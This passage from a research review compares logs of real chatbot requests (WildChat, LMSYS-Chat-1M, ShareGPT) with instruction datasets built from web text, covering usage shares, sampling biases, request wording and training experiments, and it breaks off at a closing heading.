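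Tamkin and colleagues then ran the same system on the public datasets. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in every dataset, but the other leading uses differed. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what a model could or would do, including a large group titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content".

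The Midjourney finding suggests that the classifier gave the same multimedia label to different kinds of request. The shares in the table above are similar, at 6.4% for WildChat and 5.9% for ChatGPT, but a large part of WildChat's share probably comes from people who wanted a paragraph to paste into another program, while ChatGPT users could get a picture.

Usage also differs between Claude.ai and ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT with an Anthropic study in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to the products having different users and partly to the Anthropic study including only requests that might involve an occupation. A single public dataset therefore cannot match the mix of requests on every assistant. WildChat's 8.8% for programming is too high for a general assistant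 like ChatGPT and perhaps too low for Claude.ai as it was in 2024.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts. Its published results can show that a request is common, but a request missing from them may still occur occasionally.

### The Australian comparison

Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, compared the 37,845 WildChat conversations with Australian IP addresses with OpenAI's global figures. The differences are very large:

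| Measure | Australian WildChat | ChatGPT worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues read this mainly as a fact about Australia, where people seem to use ChatGPT to get tasks done. They caution that the comparison isn't controlled and that WildChat doesn't represent all ChatGPT use, so the numbers mix differences between countries with differences between datasets. Their own figures suggest that the dataset matters more. They also labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and work accounted for 40.9% of conversations in the United Kingdom, 51.0% in the United States, 53.0% in Canada and 83.8% in China, all above the global ChatGPT figure.

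The labels may also mean different things in the two studies. OpenAI's classifier labels a message as work if it seems to be part of someone's employment. Ma and colleagues describe work as including academic and "productivity-oriented" activity, which would include a lot of homework. The figures for intent are also hard to reconcile with those for topic. Seeking information and practical guidance together make up 34.9% of the Australian conversations, but only 13.9% are labelled "asking". So in at least 21% of conversations, a request for information or guidance must have another label, usually "doing". Some of those labels are legitimate, since a personal training plan is both guidance and a product. But Ma and colleagues relied on the earlier validation and didn't check these classifiers by hand on their own data, so the 35-point gap in "doing" is weak evidence about Australians.

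Ma and colleagues' most striking result is a surge in self-expression, which was generally below 10% of monthly conversations until late 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. They suggest that people were broadening their use to personal and reflective subjects. However, the topic combines relationships and personal reflection with role play and greetings. Conversations consisting of greetings or chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, so nearly all of them stopped after one reply. A script that sends "hi" to check whether a free chatbot is working would produce the same pattern. By OpenAI's count, expressing was under 14% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. Anyone citing the surge as evidence of emotional reliance on assistants would first need to separate out the greetings.

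### Where the biases come from

WildChat offers free access without an account, which affects who uses it and what they ask. The Allen Institute for AI warns that anonymity may encourage conversations that users would avoid on a site that requires registration, and Mireshghallah and colleagues think it may attract sensitive or disallowed tasks. WildChat would then be a richer source of such requests than ChatGPT. But its users have also agreed to the release of their chats, which gives someone with a confidential work document a good reason to go elsewhere.

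Visitors to the website that supplied LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations often came to test the models. Questions about the model itself make up 4.7% of the dataset's conversations, compared with 0.4% on ChatGPT. People comparing two chatbots may also type a riddle or request a poem even if they have no use for the answer. Such prompts come from real users but are weak evidence of what those users want from an assistant day to day.

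A few heavy users can also change the totals. Story generation is the most frequent task in a random sample of English WildChat conversations. When Mireshghallah and colleagues took only one conversation per IP address, it fell behind explanation, information retrieval, code generation and editing. They conclude that it ranked first because of a small number of power users. Their filtered sample also excluded prompts that shared their first 20 characters with another prompt, so some of the drop may reflect repeated prompts. The two explanations overlap, because a person who often asks for the same kind of story is likely to reuse the opening of the prompt.

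Sampling one conversation per address isn't always the right correction. It estimates what a typical user asks, while OpenAI's shares describe the typical message, so heavy users count for more in them too. But ChatGPT handles over two billion messages a day, so no individual can noticeably change its shares, whereas one person's repeated requests can noticeably change WildChat's.

Automated prompts are a related problem. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by meaning and found that two of the groups contained many near-identical prompts, perhaps submitted in batches by scripts. They caution that the results might not reflect real-world topics. They had also removed prompts shorter than 32 characters, which would have excluded a message like the Warsaw student's "Timetable?" Tamkin and colleagues also found automated use on a company's own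 product, where a network of accounts used free Claude.ai access to write search-engine spam. Anthropic banned the network. Makers of a dataset without account information have much less evidence for identifying such networks.

Cleaning also changes what the logs contain. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in their dataset, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5% of all the conversations in it. The public version of WildChat-4.8M lacks about a third of the full version. Developers have good reason to exclude abusive text, but OpenAI's tool also flags self-harm, so the filter may remove messages from people in distress. A developer who finds few such messages in the public version can't conclude that few people sent them.

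Privacy filters can also remove everyday requests from public logs. Zheng and colleagues tried to drop every conversation that contained personally identifiable information. Mireshghallah and colleagues later found such information in 48% of WildChat's translation requests, even after its makers had removed some. Many of these were probably ordinary requests about letters or documents with names in them. A thorough filter that deletes whole conversations would remove many everyday requests, while one that only masks the names would keep them.

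Age also affects the mix of requests. Among ChatGPT users who state their age, those aged 18 to 25 send about 46% of messages. Only about 23% of messages from users under 26 concern work, and the share rises with age until 66. Public datasets, including WildChat, don't record users' ages, so researchers can't adjust for age or tell how many users are children. OpenAI's study excludes children as far as possible.

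### Users learn how to ask from the assistant they have

Even a perfect log would record only the requests that people made to a particular assistant. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The study separated the task in each conversation's first message from the reusable wording around it, such as "can you write me", so that it could compare how a person phrased requests across different tasks.

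Most users settled into a small set of phrasings within a handful of conversations and reused them for very different tasks. Wording from a user's earliest conversations was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. Users who varied their phrasing more at the start kept using the service longer. These habits weren't completely fixed. Users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again, and users in general tended to keep separate phrasings for separate kinds of task, most clearly for social and emotional support.

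Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim, and the data wouldn't support one. A person may switch to a stronger model because they have a new kind of task, which could also explain the new wording. Curious people might both experiment more and stay longer. The early persistence is harder to explain in these ways, though some of it must come from habits people brought from search engines or ChatGPT itself. In either case, the wording in a log partly reflects what had worked for the user before.

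User requests also depend on the assistant. On the LMSYS website, the moderation tool flagged a user message in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B and 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, a larger version of the same model, over the same five months. Users may have heard that the larger model wrote better erotica, or a few people may have sent thousands of prompts. A researcher who had only the Vicuna-33B logs would misjudge what the public wants from a chatbot.

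New features have changed what people ask ChatGPT to do. Multimedia requests spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation capabilities, and stayed higher afterwards. People also try more kinds of task as they get used to an assistant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks.

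Developers can't tell from the counts in older logs whether a request is rare because few people wanted it or because few people thought a chatbot could do it. LMSYS-Chat-1M records what people asked the models available in mid-2023, and many of WildChat's conversations are with GPT-3.5. Agentic requests are an obvious example, since someone using a plain chat window had little reason to ask it to go through their inbox and book flights.

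## How far apart are web-derived tasks and logged requests?

Web-derived tasks and logged requests can cover much the same subjects but differ in what people want done. In the published comparisons, the clearest difference is that datasets made from web text consist mostly of questions that ask for information, while users also ask assistants to write, edit and fix things. How much the topics differ depends on which log a researcher uses. The wording also differs, but this is harder to measure.

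### Academic tasks in 2023

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made an early large-scale comparison between about 94,000 samples of ShareGPT conversations and 2,911 datasets that researchers used to train and test language models. GPT-4 summarised each request and named its task type in its own words. This produced 13,783 task types, from email editing to dream analysis, which the researchers merged into groups. Three graduate students checked the labels on 100 samples and found none that were completely wrong.

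More than two thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification (picking a label from a fixed list). Nearly all ShareGPT users wanted free-form text. Help with writing made up 21.3% of their requests and help with code 19.9%. Another 23% or so fell into six groups that researchers had neglected or had studied in a very different form: analysis (7.3%), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%).

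Planning is one task that takes a different form in user requests. Researchers had worked on it since the 1960s, but in their benchmarks a model typically had to stack blocks in a given order. One ShareGPT user wanted a route from London to Nice and back to Calais for a trip with their daughter, with dates for each stop, at most five hours of driving a day, and breaks to charge an electric car.

The two sides of this comparison count different things. The figure of two thirds counts each dataset once, whether it has a hundred examples or a million, so it describes what researchers were building, not the mix that any model was trained on. ShareGPT's users also chose which conversations to share. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because newer instruction datasets start from web documents or users' queries instead of academic tasks.

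### The case for queries found on the web

A year later, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, argued that the web is a better source of real queries than chat logs. They wanted the questions in their language model test to match what people ask, so they collected queries from Common Crawl.

The researchers first prompted Vicuna-33B to pick out user queries in part of the crawl, which gave about 20,000 candidates. GPT-4 corrected the labels, and the researchers trained Vicuna on the corrected set to detect queries. On their own test sets, the trained detector found more than 99% of the queries, and more than 98% of the passages it picked were queries. It then found 2 million queries in the crawl. GPT-4 Turbo removed text that was not a query, along with queries involving images or other media.

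To compare these queries with benchmarks and chat logs, Ni and colleagues drew 1,000 queries from most of the datasets and computed an embedding for each. They reduced each embedding to two coordinates to plot all the queries on one map, and had GPT-4 summarise the topics in each of 16 regions. Social interactions were at the bottom of the map, and programming and mathematics were at the top.

ShareGPT was the closest dataset to the web queries. LMSYS-Chat-1M and another collection from the Chatbot Arena website contained more technical queries. The chat logs were generally closer to the web queries than the benchmarks were. Two of the benchmarks that best matched real queries were made from Google searches.

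Ni and colleagues attribute this pattern to the number of people behind each source. They estimate that the internet had 5.4 billion users in 2023 and ChatGPT had 100 million, compared with about 200,000 each for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Small groups have peculiar interests, which a larger population should dilute. ShareGPT has the largest population of the chat logs and is also the closest to the web, which fits this explanation. Its closeness also suggests that the detector finds real queries, since random web text would be unlikely to match what people ask ChatGPT.

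The shortage of everyday topics in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M supports part of this case. The web contains questions from people who have never tried a chatbot, so it could help correct that shortage. Ni and colleagues also acknowledge that their web queries reflect errors by the detector and biases in both Common Crawl and the people who post online. They allow that the small gap between ShareGPT and the web could mean that either one departs from real use.

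### Why a large population is not enough

The figure of 5.4 billion counts everyone online, not the people who wrote the queries. Two million queries can have at most two million authors, or about one internet user in 2,700. The version of ShareGPT that Ouyang and colleagues used also represents a limited group. It came from about 51,000 conversations, so it represents at most 51,000 people, fewer than WildChat does. How people enter a sample matters more than the size of the population they come from. Someone who posts a question in public may differ from someone who asks a chatbot in private, and the same person may ask the chatbot about things they would never post.

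The kind of product also changes the mix. *Search Arena* (2025) compares prompts to assistants that can search the web with prompts from Text Arena, where people try out ordinary chatbots:

| Kind of request | Assistants with web search | Ordinary chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts about real people, events or products | 61% | 25% |
| Technical comparisons and buying advice | 16% | 4% |
| Programming help | 8% | 23% |
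| Step-by-step solutions and explanations | 4% | 21% |
| Creative writing | 5% | 20% |

Both sets come from people who chose to try out AI models, so having billions of users rather than thousands can't explain these gaps. People ask for different things when they expect a search engine, and questions on web pages were usually meant for a third audience, other people. The number of users also can't explain why WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ considerably in their mix of requests, because the two have almost equal numbers of users.

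Another limitation of the map, which Ni and colleagues report, is that it mainly shows topic. Suppose that half the requests in each of two datasets are about cars and half are about health. The first dataset contains only questions. In the second, half the requests on each subject are questions and half are writing tasks, such as a complaint to a garage or a letter to a doctor. The topics match perfectly, but half the requests in one dataset would have to change type to match the other.

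Logs of real requests differ in what users want the assistant to do, which a map of topics could miss entirely. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort 1.8 million prompts by purpose. Requests for information ranged from 42% of prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M to 74% of those donated by about 1,000 survey participants. They were the largest category in every source except WildChat, where 56% of prompts were requests to create or transform text.

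A close match in topic doesn't make a dataset a good substitute for users, either. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, overlaps well with real queries on the map. But the ranking of models on BoolQ correlates at only 0.37 with their ranking by users' votes on Chatbot Arena. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, covers a narrow range of topics, yet its correlation is 0.78.

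The detector finds 99% of queries, but that figure covers only text that looks like a query. It can't find requests that never reach the web. A chat message such as "10 more" makes no sense without the conversation around it, and few people publish a private letter with a note asking someone to shorten it.

The detector's precision on the open web could also be lower than 98%. Suppose half of the passages in the test set were queries. The reported scores would then mean that the detector wrongly accepts about 2% of non-queries. If only one web passage in 20 is a query, 1,000 passages contain 50 queries, and the detector finds nearly all of them. But it also accepts about 19 of the 950 non-queries, so about 28% of the passages it accepts are mistakes. The quality of the web sample therefore depends heavily on how well GPT-4 Turbo cleaned it.

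It is also unclear how much of the web the sample covers. *MixEval* says the 2 million queries came from all of Common Crawl, but *MixEval-X* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure and says they came from a subset. The subset is more plausible, since Yue and colleagues found more than twice as many question-answer pairs in a small, targeted selection of Common Crawl's pages.

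Web queries are therefore useful evidence of what subjects people want information about, including people missing from the chat logs, but they don't reliably show how often people want an assistant to do something other than answer a question.

### Questions and tasks in FineInstructions

FineInstructions allows a more direct test because its makers published a breakdown of its contents. Patel and colleagues had Llama-3.3 70B label the templates behind about 1.08 billion finished instructions. The table compares four of these labels with the nearest categories in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, which covers May 2024 to June 2025.

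| FineInstructions label | Share | Nearest ChatGPT category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.25% | Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Mathematics | 0.58% | Technical help, including programming and data analysis | 7.6% |
| Personal life | 14.74% | No close equivalent | – |
| Tasks rather than questions | 6.42% | Doing | 40% |

The difference in tasks is the most important and the best supported. FineInstructions and OpenAI define tasks in close but not identical ways. FineInstructions counts a request to write a critique of a performance as a task and a request to recall a fact as a question. OpenAI separates doing from asking but also has a third category, expressing, which FineInstructions lacks. If expressing is excluded, doing makes up 45% of the remaining ChatGPT messages over the whole period and 40% in late June 2025.

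If the model labeled too few instructions as tasks, that could explain some of the gap, but not all of it, given where the templates came from. About half of the instructions come from search-engine questions and about 27% from questions on Reddit. If none of those are tasks, at most 23% of the instructions could be. That limit is approximate because some Reddit users ask for help with writing, but the share of tasks would still be well below 40%.

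Most of the tasks may come from the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M templates, which supply about 15% of the instructions. If 40% of those instructions were tasks, they would contribute 6 percentage points, nearly all of the 6.42%.

The figure for code is less reliable. OpenAI gives each message one topic, while a FineInstructions template can have several labels, but this should raise the share for code, so it can't explain the low figure. A likelier explanation is that the labels describe templates, whose subject may be clear only once the blanks are filled. One template is a question about how to perform some action with a "service, system, or platform", and nothing in it indicates programming. In a finished example, it became a question about creating a GraphQL schema and connecting to a MongoDB database.

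The true share of code is therefore probably higher than 0.25%, by an unknown amount. The problem hardly affects the label for tasks, because "Write a critique of" introduces a task whatever fills the blank. Mathematics may be undercounted in the same way as code, and is also hard to isolate in OpenAI's figures because some requests for mathematics homework help may count as tutoring.

The comparison is weakest for personal life, because OpenAI divides everyday matters among categories such as health, relationships, cooking and how-to advice, and it is unclear which of these the FineInstructions label would include. The label's 14.74% share at least shows that the dataset isn't short of personal subjects the way it is short of tasks. Medicine makes up 10.4% of the dataset, compared with 5.7% for health and self-care on ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean the dataset contains many messages from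 worried patients.

Another large gap may come mostly from differences in definition. Patel and colleagues label 11% of the instructions as requiring reasoning over knowledge, such as comparing two things. Ceron and colleagues class 60% of the information-seeking queries in chat logs as analytical, meaning that they need more than a fact that a single source can verify. But their analytical category includes explanations of how to do something, so a plain how-to question would count.

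FineInstructions would be closer to what users ask assistants with web search than to what they ask ordinary chatbots, because half of its instructions come from search-engine questions. In the *Search Arena* comparison, requests for facts dominate for assistants with web search, and programming and creative writing are much less common than for ordinary chatbots. FineInstructions is also meant for pre-training, so developers can add code and writing tasks at later stages.

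Small shares of a large dataset still amount to many examples. By the published percentages, FineInstructions contains about 2.7 million instructions about code, 6.3 million about mathematics and 69 million tasks. A developer can give these more weight, but that won't add requests about users' own files, which the pipeline can't make.

### How people word their requests

Two datasets with the same topics and purposes can still differ in wording. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined how people speak to a chatbot by comparing WildChat messages with requests that people made to each other. The study started with the opening messages of 317,373 conversations. Removing repetitive messages and those that made no request, such as direct questions of fact, left 211,414 requests from 18,964 users.

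They then divided each message into four parts: the request, its context, any role the user gave the assistant, and the remaining words that frame the request. In "Can you help me to translate this letter?", the frame is "Can you help me to". If the user pastes in the letter, its text counts as context. A human annotator labelled a small set of messages, and GPT-4o and a smaller model learned from them. Where the two models disagreed on new messages, the annotator chose the better answer or wrote a new one. The models' agreement rate rose from 57% to 87% over three rounds, and the smaller model then labelled the full set.

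Zhu and colleagues compared WildChat messages with requests between Wikipedia editors and between StackExchange members. Framing words took up a smaller share of the WildChat messages, and each user's framing words were less varied. They measured variety by dividing the number of different words in a moving window of text by the total number of words in it, then averaging across windows, so a user who begins every message with "write me a" scores low.

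Part of the difference comes from bare commands, such as "Write an article about jogging." But the difference remained even among conversational messages, which contain signs such as a greeting, "please" or "you". The two collections of requests between people came from different websites but closely resembled each other. This suggests that the wording depends more on whether the listener is a person than on the site.

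Someone who asks a stranger for a favour usually has to explain why and show some appreciation, but a chatbot will respond without either, so the result doesn't mean that chatbot users are rude. Forum posts can therefore contain social phrasing that users drop when they write to an assistant. Search-engine questions have little of this phrasing, so a dataset like FineInstructions may differ less from chat logs in this respect than one made entirely from forum posts.

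The comparison leaves out direct questions, which are probably the most common kind of request in FineInstructions. The StackExchange messages are requests to particular members, so they may be worded differently from the questions that open threads. Most of the data is in English. WildChat also has an unusual set of users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

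#### Context, length and roles

People supply more context as they gain experience. Zhu and colleagues compared the first and twentieth requests of people who had used WildChat for more than two weeks. In the first, people usually asked for one or two simple things, while in the twentieth they more often included background or text to work on. A log of mostly first attempts would therefore understate how much context regular users provide.

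Pasted text also makes average lengths misleading. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examines the 200 longest of 2.3 million different WildChat prompts and a random sample of 500. The longer prompts were mostly attempts to make the model ignore its rules, or coding and writing requests with large blocks of pasted material. WildChat's average of nearly 300 tokens per user turn is therefore a poor measure of how much people type themselves.

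The 4,000 benchmark questions that Ni and colleagues chose for their similarity to web queries are much shorter, averaging 23 tokens. Some come with a passage to read, which adds about 12 tokens per question on average. Ni and colleagues limited the length of those passages, which partly explains the short average.

A smaller difference is that users sometimes assign the model a role. One ShareGPT user told the model to act as a "resume evaluator" and gave it rules for awarding points. Forum questions provide few such examples because people rarely tell a stranger what role to play. But Zhu and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of the WildChat sessions they studied assign a role, so a developer who filled a training set with such prompts would overrepresent them.

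#### Requests that depend on earlier messages

Many chat messages don't name the action the user wants. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) gives the example "below is my essay", which could be a request for corrections or for comments. In the shared conversations it analyses, the share of prompts that stated the action fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. The drop was smaller for opening messages, so much of it seems to come from longer conversations, in which a user can write "here is the song" and expect a translation because the previous messages were about translation.

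Opening messages are a minority in longer conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives this breakdown of user messages in WildChat conversations with more than one turn:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Opening message | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Positive feedback | 1.3% |

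Some of the new requests would make sense alone, particularly where the user opened with "hi" and then asked the real question. The further attempts, which make up 31% of the messages, usually wouldn't, because they depend on what the assistant has just written and what the user disliked about it.

The web-derived datasets described so far mostly pair one complete instruction with one answer. One How2Everything task from Chang and colleagues is to explain how to check a car seat as airline baggage "by following a specific procedure", and the reference answer runs from packing the seat to claiming for damage. A user might first ask whether the airline will take the seat, then mention that they have no box. Forum threads contain exchanges like that, but a pipeline that keeps only one question and one answer discards the follow-ups.

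## Does training on real requests make a better assistant?

Real requests probably make better training material for open-ended work such as writing and editing, but many comparisons exaggerate the benefit. Most experiments that change the instructions also change the responses, and the choice of model that writes the responses can matter more than where the instructions came from. Few experiments isolate the effect of the instructions by starting from the same model and keeping the amount of data and the source of the responses the same.

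### InstructGPT and academic tasks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early comparison. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 on prompts from customers and from about 40 contractors, who also wrote responses and ranked the model's own attempts. The researchers then tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two academic collections, FLAN and T0, which turn existing language-processing datasets into instructions.

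The researchers tested all three models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%. The researchers attribute this partly to the mix of tasks. Academic collections favour classification and question answering, which are easy to grade automatically, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

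InstructGPT also had the advantage of learning from the contractors' rankings. A version without that stage still beat both academic models, so the rankings can't explain the whole difference. The style of the responses might, because the contractors wrote full answers for people to read, while the correct answer to an academic task is often a label or a short phrase. Today's web-derived tasks usually come with full answers too, so InstructGPT's win is weak evidence against training on them.

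### Comparing collections of real conversations

*From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tuned on different collections of human instructions. The scores come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares each response with one from a fixed reference model. A score of 14.62 means the tuned model won about 15% of the comparisons, after a correction for the judge's preference for long responses.

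| Training data | Size of collection | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 48,000 conversations | 4.51 |
| Chatbot Arena | 33,000 conversations | 5.17 |
| ShareGPT | 62,000 conversations | 9.13 |
| WildChat | 652,000 conversations | 14.62 |
| RealQuestions | 29,000 instructions | 16.77 |

WildChat may have scored higher than ShareGPT for reasons other than the usefulness of its users' questions. It is about ten times as large, and the responses in the collections came from different sources. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Chatbot Arena's came from a range of models, some of them much weaker. The WildChat score also appears to come from earlier work, whereas Zhu, Xu and colleagues evaluated the ShareGPT model themselves. RealQuestions is their own selection of challenging opening messages from seven datasets. They replaced the original responses, so its high score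 may be due as much to the new responses as to the choice of messages.

*WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) shows how much the responses can matter. Feuer and Hegde kept WildChat's user messages, had more than 50 open models write new responses, and tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six sources. AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13.44 with responses from Command R+ to 41.00 with responses from Qwen2.5-72B. This range of about 28 points is more than twice the gap between Open Assistant and WildChat in the table, although the two studies used slightly different base models and different judges. Responses from larger models weren't always better for training, since Command R+ has 104 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion.

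Part of the range reflects style. On 80 test questions, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times and the model trained on its responses used it 808 times. Llama-3.3 70B used it 406 times and the model trained on its responses used it 331 times. The six tuned models hardly differed on tests of knowledge, scoring between 28% and 31% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A high AlpacaEval score can therefore come from thorough, well-organised responses without any gain in knowledge.

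Feuer and Hegde found that adding more conversations with WildChat's original responses soon stopped helping much, while adding more with newer models' responses kept helping. This gives developers a reason to keep the requests in an old log and replace the responses.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compare the two logs more fairly, although that wasn't their aim. They took 20,000 conversations each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, had GPT-4o-mini write new responses for both sets, and trained two 7B models on each. On MT-Bench, which has two-turn questions scored out of 10, Vicuna-7B scored 6.37 with the LMSYS data and 6.19 with WildChat, while Mistral-7B scored 6.02 and 5.96. WildChat was clearly ahead only for Mistral-7B on WildBench, where it scored 56, compared with 49 for LMSYS. WildBench consists of difficult requests from WildChat users, so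 it favours models trained on WildChat. Most of the difference between the logs disappeared when the response writer and amount of data were the same.

### FineInstructions against ordinary web text

FineInstructions takes its templates from queries that people typed, which allows a test at the scale of pre-training. Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same web collection, using about 300 billion tokens for each. One model learned from the original text, and the others from text that earlier methods had rephrased or turned into questions.

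The table gives each model's accuracy on MixEval, the test that Ni and colleagues built to resemble web queries. It also shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model's responses on AlpacaEval. Patel and colleagues ran the AlpacaEval comparison with and without the last step of their pipeline, which discards weak question-answer pairs.

| Pre-training data | MixEval | FineInstructions wins, unfiltered | FineInstructions wins, filtered |
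|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 24.0% | 54.9% | 63.6% |
| Rephrased web text | 22.8% | 58.4% | 65.1% |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC's mixture of methods | 24.5% | 55.7% | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | – | – |

The comparison with generated questions is the most informative, because both models learned from questions and answers. FineInstructions scored about 6 points higher on MixEval. Its use of people's queries may explain the gap, but the answers also differ, since FineInstructions copies most of each answer from the document. FineInstructions also draws mostly on questions from search engines and forums, which suits MixEval because that test resembles web queries. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value of chat logs.

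Nearly two thirds of FineInstructions' lead over an even 50% split on AlpacaEval came from filtering out weak pairs. Against the model trained on original web text, it won 54.9% of comparisons without the filter and 63.6% with it. The filter made almost no difference on MixEval, where the unfiltered version scored 33.3%.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the format helps a model absorb knowledge, but the breakdown of MixEval scores only partly supports this. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, FineInstructions scored 20.9%, compared with 20.4% for original web text and 23.0% for generated questions. Accuracy rose much more on DROP, which asks about a supplied passage (from 13.6% to 38.0%), and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25% (from 28.0% to 45.2%). Much of the improvement may come from learning to use a passage or choose an answer. Developers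 normally teach web-trained models to do this through instruction tuning, which the web-trained model in this comparison never received.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an experiment that adds instruction tuning. Two models with 600 million parameters, one pre-trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, were then trained on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. They still scored 11 to 17 points below a model whose pre-training data were entirely synthetic and already contained instructions and answers. The benefit of putting instructions into pre-training may therefore survive instruction tuning, although the tuning added only about 0.2% to the web models' training compute. The benefit also doesn't seem to require logged requests, since synthetic data produced it.

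### Inventing a user for a web page

Zhu, Xu and colleagues tried to make web-derived tasks more realistic by giving each one an imagined user. For each instruction in RealQuestions, they found a related web page and had a model describe who might send that instruction and why. They then gave a smaller model a new web page and some of these examples. The smaller model invented a person with a reason to ask for help and wrote that person's request.

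One page is an abstract about testing thyroid samples for several mutations at once. The model invented a medical researcher who asks how to design a diagnostic tool that uses the technique in the abstract and avoids the shortcomings of existing tests. The page doesn't supply the researcher's purpose, but the request still repeats much of the abstract and sounds more like a research proposal than a chat message.

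This is typical of the dataset. Zhu, Xu and colleagues scored instructions on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and technical accuracy. Only about 4% of the 690,000 real instructions met all seven, compared with 45% of the synthetic ones before filtering. The researchers considered difficult tasks better for training and discarded synthetic instructions that met fewer than three criteria, partly because these tended to be unclear or ambiguous. The synthetic instructions therefore ask for harder tasks than real users do, and explain them more clearly.

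The imagined situations improved the training data. A model trained on 100,000 of these instructions scored 15.63 on AlpacaEval, while models trained on instructions written without a page or an imagined user scored about 10.7. The experiment removed the page and the person together, so it can't show which helped. With a million instructions, the score rose to 18.87, above the 14.62 of a model trained on WildChat. A model trained on the 10 million pairs that Yue and colleagues extracted from web pages scored 18.5, although it also trained on separate mathematics and code datasets. None of these comparisons keeps the response writer constant, but they show that a model can outscore one trained on WildChat on AlpacaEval without training directly on logged requests.

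### Changing only the user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the user's contribution. They trained a 3B assistant with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and those that score well become more likely. The assistant talked to a simulated user, and two judge models scored the conversation. Every condition used the same starting assistant, judges and scoring rules.

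Each simulator received a goal that a model had extracted from a WildChat conversation, such as rewriting a text concisely. The assistants therefore practised on similar subjects and purposes, and the main difference was how their simulated users behaved.

| Simulated user | Win rate against the starting assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|
| A model told to play a user | 55.4% |
| The same, but with a real user's opening message | 59.9% |
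| A model told to play a user with a given personality | 61.3% |
| A model trained on WildChat users' messages | 68.4% |

Training with real opening messages improved the assistant modestly. It beat the assistant trained with role play throughout in 55.2% of direct comparisons. Training with a simulator that had learned from users' messages made a larger difference, and the resulting assistant won 60.0% of comparisons against the one trained with real openings. Much of a log's value therefore seems to come from how people continue a conversation. Models playing users tend to be cooperative and orderly, whereas people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

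WildBench's requests come from WildChat, which favours the simulator trained on that dataset. But a study with 283 people produced a similar result. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the starting assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with role play 57.3% of the time. They preferred the role-play assistant to the starting assistant only 50.6% of the time, so training with role play had no detectable benefit for them.

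The benefit was largest on creative writing, role playing and editing. On these tasks, the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator met 10 to 13 percentage points more of WildBench's checklist requirements than the one trained with simple role play. The two assistants did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on solving the problem, while open-ended work depends on following what the user wants as the conversation develops. Web-derived datasets also tend to lack writing and editing tasks.

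Enlarging the WildChat-trained user simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate against the starting assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%, but this doesn't clearly show that a larger simulator helps. Suh and colleagues didn't train an assistant on web-derived tasks, so their result applies to those tasks only indirectly. However, the web-based pipelines also tend to produce complete, orderly messages, and most produce no follow-ups.

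### What web-derived tasks teach well

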